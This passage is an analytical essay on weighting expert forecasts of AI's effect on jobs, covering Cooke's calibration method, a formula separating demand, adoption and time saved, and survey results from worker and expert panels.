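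These averages count everyone equally. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain how it works:

1. Each expert answers a set of calibration questions, often about ten. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value.
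2. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy. Someone who gives ten such ranges should expect about one true value to fall outside them. If three do, the chance of doing at least that badly through bad luck is 0.07. For four it is 0.01, and for five 0.002.
3. The analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight. Accuracy varies much more than informativeness, so nobody can make up for being wrong by sounding precise.
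5. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. The researchers set each expert's weight from their answers to 80% of a study's questions, then scored the combined forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies.

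This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from its inventor and uses his scoring formula. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier test for judging the weights with the same formula and questions that had produced them. The newer test uses different questions to judge the weights, but still the same formula. The weighted forecasts also scored better overall because they were narrower, although their accuracy score was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54).

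An individual expert's weight can change greatly with the choice of calibration questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%.

Much of the benefit may come from asking for ranges, which requires no weights. When officials asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their best guesses was 533, and the true answer was 200. Combining their full distributions with equal weights gave a median close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging best guesses typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from combining them with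 Cooke's weights. The researchers call the second figure a 65% reduction in error, but it is a 39% reduction, since 1 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.61. The weights seem to have been set using the same questions used to measure the errors, so their modest advantage is probably overstated.

If the method were used on workers and developers, whoever chose the mix of calibration questions would largely decide which group got more weight. The questions have to come from an expert's own field, because experts do no better than anyone else on general knowledge. A translator could estimate what share of a large agency's contracts last year were for post-editing, and a developer could estimate a new model's score on a forthcoming test.

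Reputation can't replace the questions. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched their experience and publications but not their performance. They also warn that there may be no experts at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour, as employment does.

### Why five occupations can't supply the weights

The record in radiology, trucking, translation, customer service and programming is far too small to calculate weights from. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. Workers and developers have each left only a handful of dated forecasts about each of these occupations, and most don't include probabilities.

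The five cases aren't independent either. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that questions with a common cause carry less information than the same number of independent questions. Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 calibration questions in three social science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Language models reached translators, call centres and programmers at about the same time, so someone who misjudged those models was probably wrong about all three.

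### Splitting the question

A developer may be the better guide to what software can do and the worse guide to whether hospitals will buy it. Giving that person a single weight ignores the difference. We can instead split an employment forecast into three quantities:

L₁/L₀ = (1 + g)(1 − as)

L₀ is the hours of human work the occupation needs now, and L₁ is the hours it will need at the forecast date. Growth in demand is g, the share of the work where people adopt the tool is a, and the share of hours the tool saves on that work is s. The formula holds because the work would take (1 + g) times as many hours as now without the tool, and the tool removes a fraction *as* of them. Langlotz's task-by-task estimate for radiologists covers only the second bracket, (1 − *as*), since he didn't model demand.

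Here is an invented occupation, ten years ahead:

| Forecaster | Hours saved where adopted (s) | Share of work adopted (a) | Growth in demand (g) | Hours needed (L₁/L₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Insider | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Mixed estimate | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The developer expects the work to shrink by 54%, and the insider expects it to grow by 15%. In the mixed estimate, the developer's forecast gets two-thirds of the weight on hours saved, one-sixth on adoption and none on demand. The result is a fall of about 2%, compared with 20% from averaging the two final forecasts.

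Most of that difference comes from the choice of weights. If we split the question but weight the two people equally on every input, we get 0.85. Splitting is therefore only as justified as trusting insiders on adoption and developers on capability. The evidence for trusting insiders on adoption is stronger, because METR's machine-learning experts made larger errors than the programmers did in estimating the time saved. Where someone has run a timed trial, its result should replace both guesses.

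To see which input matters most, we can start from the mixed estimate and change one input at a time to each person's value:

| Input changed | With the insider's value | With the developer's value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved (0.15 or 0.60) | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Adoption (0.30 or 0.90) | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Demand (0.20 or 0) | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

Adoption changes the answer most because the two forecasters disagree about it most, though an equal change in demand growth has a larger effect. Ten more percentage points of demand growth add 0.08 to the hours needed, while ten more points of adoption remove 0.05.

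The developer's estimate of zero extra demand is also hard to defend. If labour is the only cost, hourly pay doesn't change, and competition passes all the savings to customers, the price falls by 54%. The developer is assuming that customers won't buy any more at less than half the price. Under these conditions, the hours needed fall only if customers' total spending on the service falls, so a forecaster could ask people who know the market whether customers would spend more or less in total if the price halved.

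### Where the formula breaks down

The formula counts hours, so it can't predict the number of jobs without an assumption about how many hours each person will work. It also requires *a* to be a share of hours. Klarna's chatbot handled two-thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents, so using the share of chats for *a* would have overestimated job losses.

New tasks can make s misleading. Time spent checking the tool's output counts against the saving, and s can be negative, as it was for METR's programmers. Automation can also create work that wasn't part of the old job, such as investigating why an automated system failed. The formula omits this work unless the forecaster adds it.

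Changes in quality make g hard to define. A radiologist who reads the same number of scans but checks each one for more diseases is producing more, though a count of scans won't show it.

The formula is least reliable when software can do the work alone, because it assumes that people will adopt the tool at the same rate for old and new work. If machines do all the additional work, growth in demand adds no hours of human work. In the mixed estimate, L₁/L₀ would then be 0.82 instead of 0.98. Something like this may already be happening in translation.

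### Questions for insiders

To answer "Will your job still exist in ten years?", a worker has to guess all three inputs at once. It is better to ask what the worker did last week, how long each task took, which cases were unusual, who had to approve the result, and what happened when something went wrong. A translator could go through the last ten machine drafts and say how long each took to fix. A call centre agent could say which of yesterday's calls needed a decision that the rules didn't cover.

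Insiders tend to be better at listing obstacles than at judging how long they will last. Truckers were right that someone has to set out warning triangles, but the government granted an exemption allowing beacons on the cab instead. The interviewer should therefore ask the developer whether the software will overcome each obstacle or the company plans to avoid it by choosing easier routes or customers.

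The worker should have used the current version of the tool, because an opinion based on last year's version may be out of date. Even experienced users shouldn't be asked to estimate the time saved from memory, because METR's programmers thought the tool had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Workers should also be able to answer privately. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Future of Work with AI Agents* that some workers may hold back honest answers because they worry about their jobs or surveillance. An outsider who promises anonymity will probably learn more than the employer would. Each person should answer alone before any group discussion, because methods that rely on discussion can fail to overcome bad group dynamics (Colson and Cooke).

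### Questions for developers

Developers should name a task, a standard and a date. Hinton's forecast that software would "do better than radiologists" would have been much easier to score in this form: "By October 2021, software working alone will detect at least as many cancers as two radiologists, with no more false alarms, on mammograms from hospitals that supplied none of its training data." A second forecast could do the same for head CT scans, and a third for noticing diseases that nobody had asked about.

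The date also needs a definition, because the first successful demonstration, the first paying customer and use by half the industry can be many years apart. A careful interviewer would ask the developer both for the year by which the chosen milestone has a 50% chance of being reached and for the chance of reaching it by a fixed year, then show the developer any inconsistency between the answers.

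Developers know some things about adoption too, such as how many customers have signed contracts and how often the software hands a case to a person. An interviewer should ask for those numbers and give a developer's view of the whole market the same weight as an outsider's. Asking privately would also help, as would talking to engineers as well as executives, because executives may be trying to impress investors.

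### What mixed panels have found

Shao and colleagues at Stanford made the most detailed comparison of workers with AI experts. Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Workers rated only tasks they were familiar with. The researchers also recruited 52 AI experts, and at least two of them rated each task. Both groups used a five-level scale of human involvement, from software that handles the task alone to software that can't function without continuous human input.

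Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected if both had spread their answers evenly at random. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks. They chose less for the remaining quarter, so these workers weren't defending every part of their jobs. They also had a positive attitude to full automation of 46.1% of the tasks.

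Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the question. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively, but they interpret the ratings as the involvement workers want. Some workers may have answered based on their wishes and others based on their view of the technology.

The experts weren't a reliable standard either. They agreed with one another only moderately, and they judged that AI could already do most of a computer programmer's tasks alone. At about the same time, METR's experienced programmers were slower with AI. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the two groups of programmers did different work, but they are another reason to measure s where possible.

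The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a broader panel between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Respondents forecast the American economy first without assuming a particular rate of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people, including all freelance software engineers and customer service agents, at most mental and physical tasks.

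The groups' forecasts differed less than the public debate suggests. Each group's median forecast for annual economic growth in 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%, and forecasts varied more within groups than between them. Knowing that someone is an economist or an AI expert therefore tells us little about their forecast, which is a reason to weight forecasters individually rather than by group.

Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16% of it, and disagreement about how capable AI would be accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. In forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for 40% and 0.2% of the variation.

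This suggests putting more effort into estimating adoption and demand than capability. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two economists may have pictured different machines when they considered "rapid" progress. The panel also probably missed people with the most extreme views. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and 27 of the final sample worked in the AI industry. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the panel's AI experts expected 8% in 2050 even with rapid progress.

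Nobody can yet say whether this mixed panel forecast the economy better than any one group would have, since its earliest economic forecasts are for 2030. The institute's standing panel, LEAP, may provide an answer sooner because its members also forecast near-term results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, they forecast the next results on METR's test of how long a task AI can complete. Such questions, if repeated, could eventually serve as calibration questions.

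A forecasting question can also easily mislead readers. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after a critic found that it had misreported one question. Respondents had predicted how others would judge the outcome rather than giving their own probability.

### If software can do the whole job

Someone who expects AI to advance quickly will object that adoption of 0.4 in ten years is too low. Adoption was slow in the past partly because each tool did one task and companies had to reorganise everyone's work around it. Software that did a whole job would require less reorganisation, since an employer could give it the same instructions and accounts as a new employee. Automation could also spread without existing companies adopting the software, because a new company with almost no staff could take their customers. Programmers' use of agents nearly doubled within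 a year, which was faster than expected from their own plans.

The economists on the panel mostly expected adoption to stay slow. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity, and expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres to hold AI back too. Even with rapid progress, their median forecast was for generative AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. But Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have relied too heavily on history, because the survey displayed past data prominently.

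The reply is most convincing where the law requires a person's signature, as in radiology, or where the work is partly physical, as in trucking. It is weaker for translation, customer service and programming, where a customer can often switch to software without anyone's permission. The objection also depends on software doing the whole job. That is a capability forecast, and like any other it needs a named standard and date.

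A forecaster who takes both views seriously can treat them as alternative situations, where a weighted average is the correct rule. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. Suppose we use that as the chance that the developer's numbers are right and otherwise keep the mixed estimate:

0.14 × 0.46 + 0.86 × 0.98 ≈ 0.91

With a 40% chance, the average would be 0.77. Neither average describes a likely outcome, because in this example the work either hardly changes or falls by more than half. The forecaster should report both outcomes and their chances, because a 14% chance of losing half the work may not matter much to someone about to retire but could easily change the mind of a student about to spend six years training.
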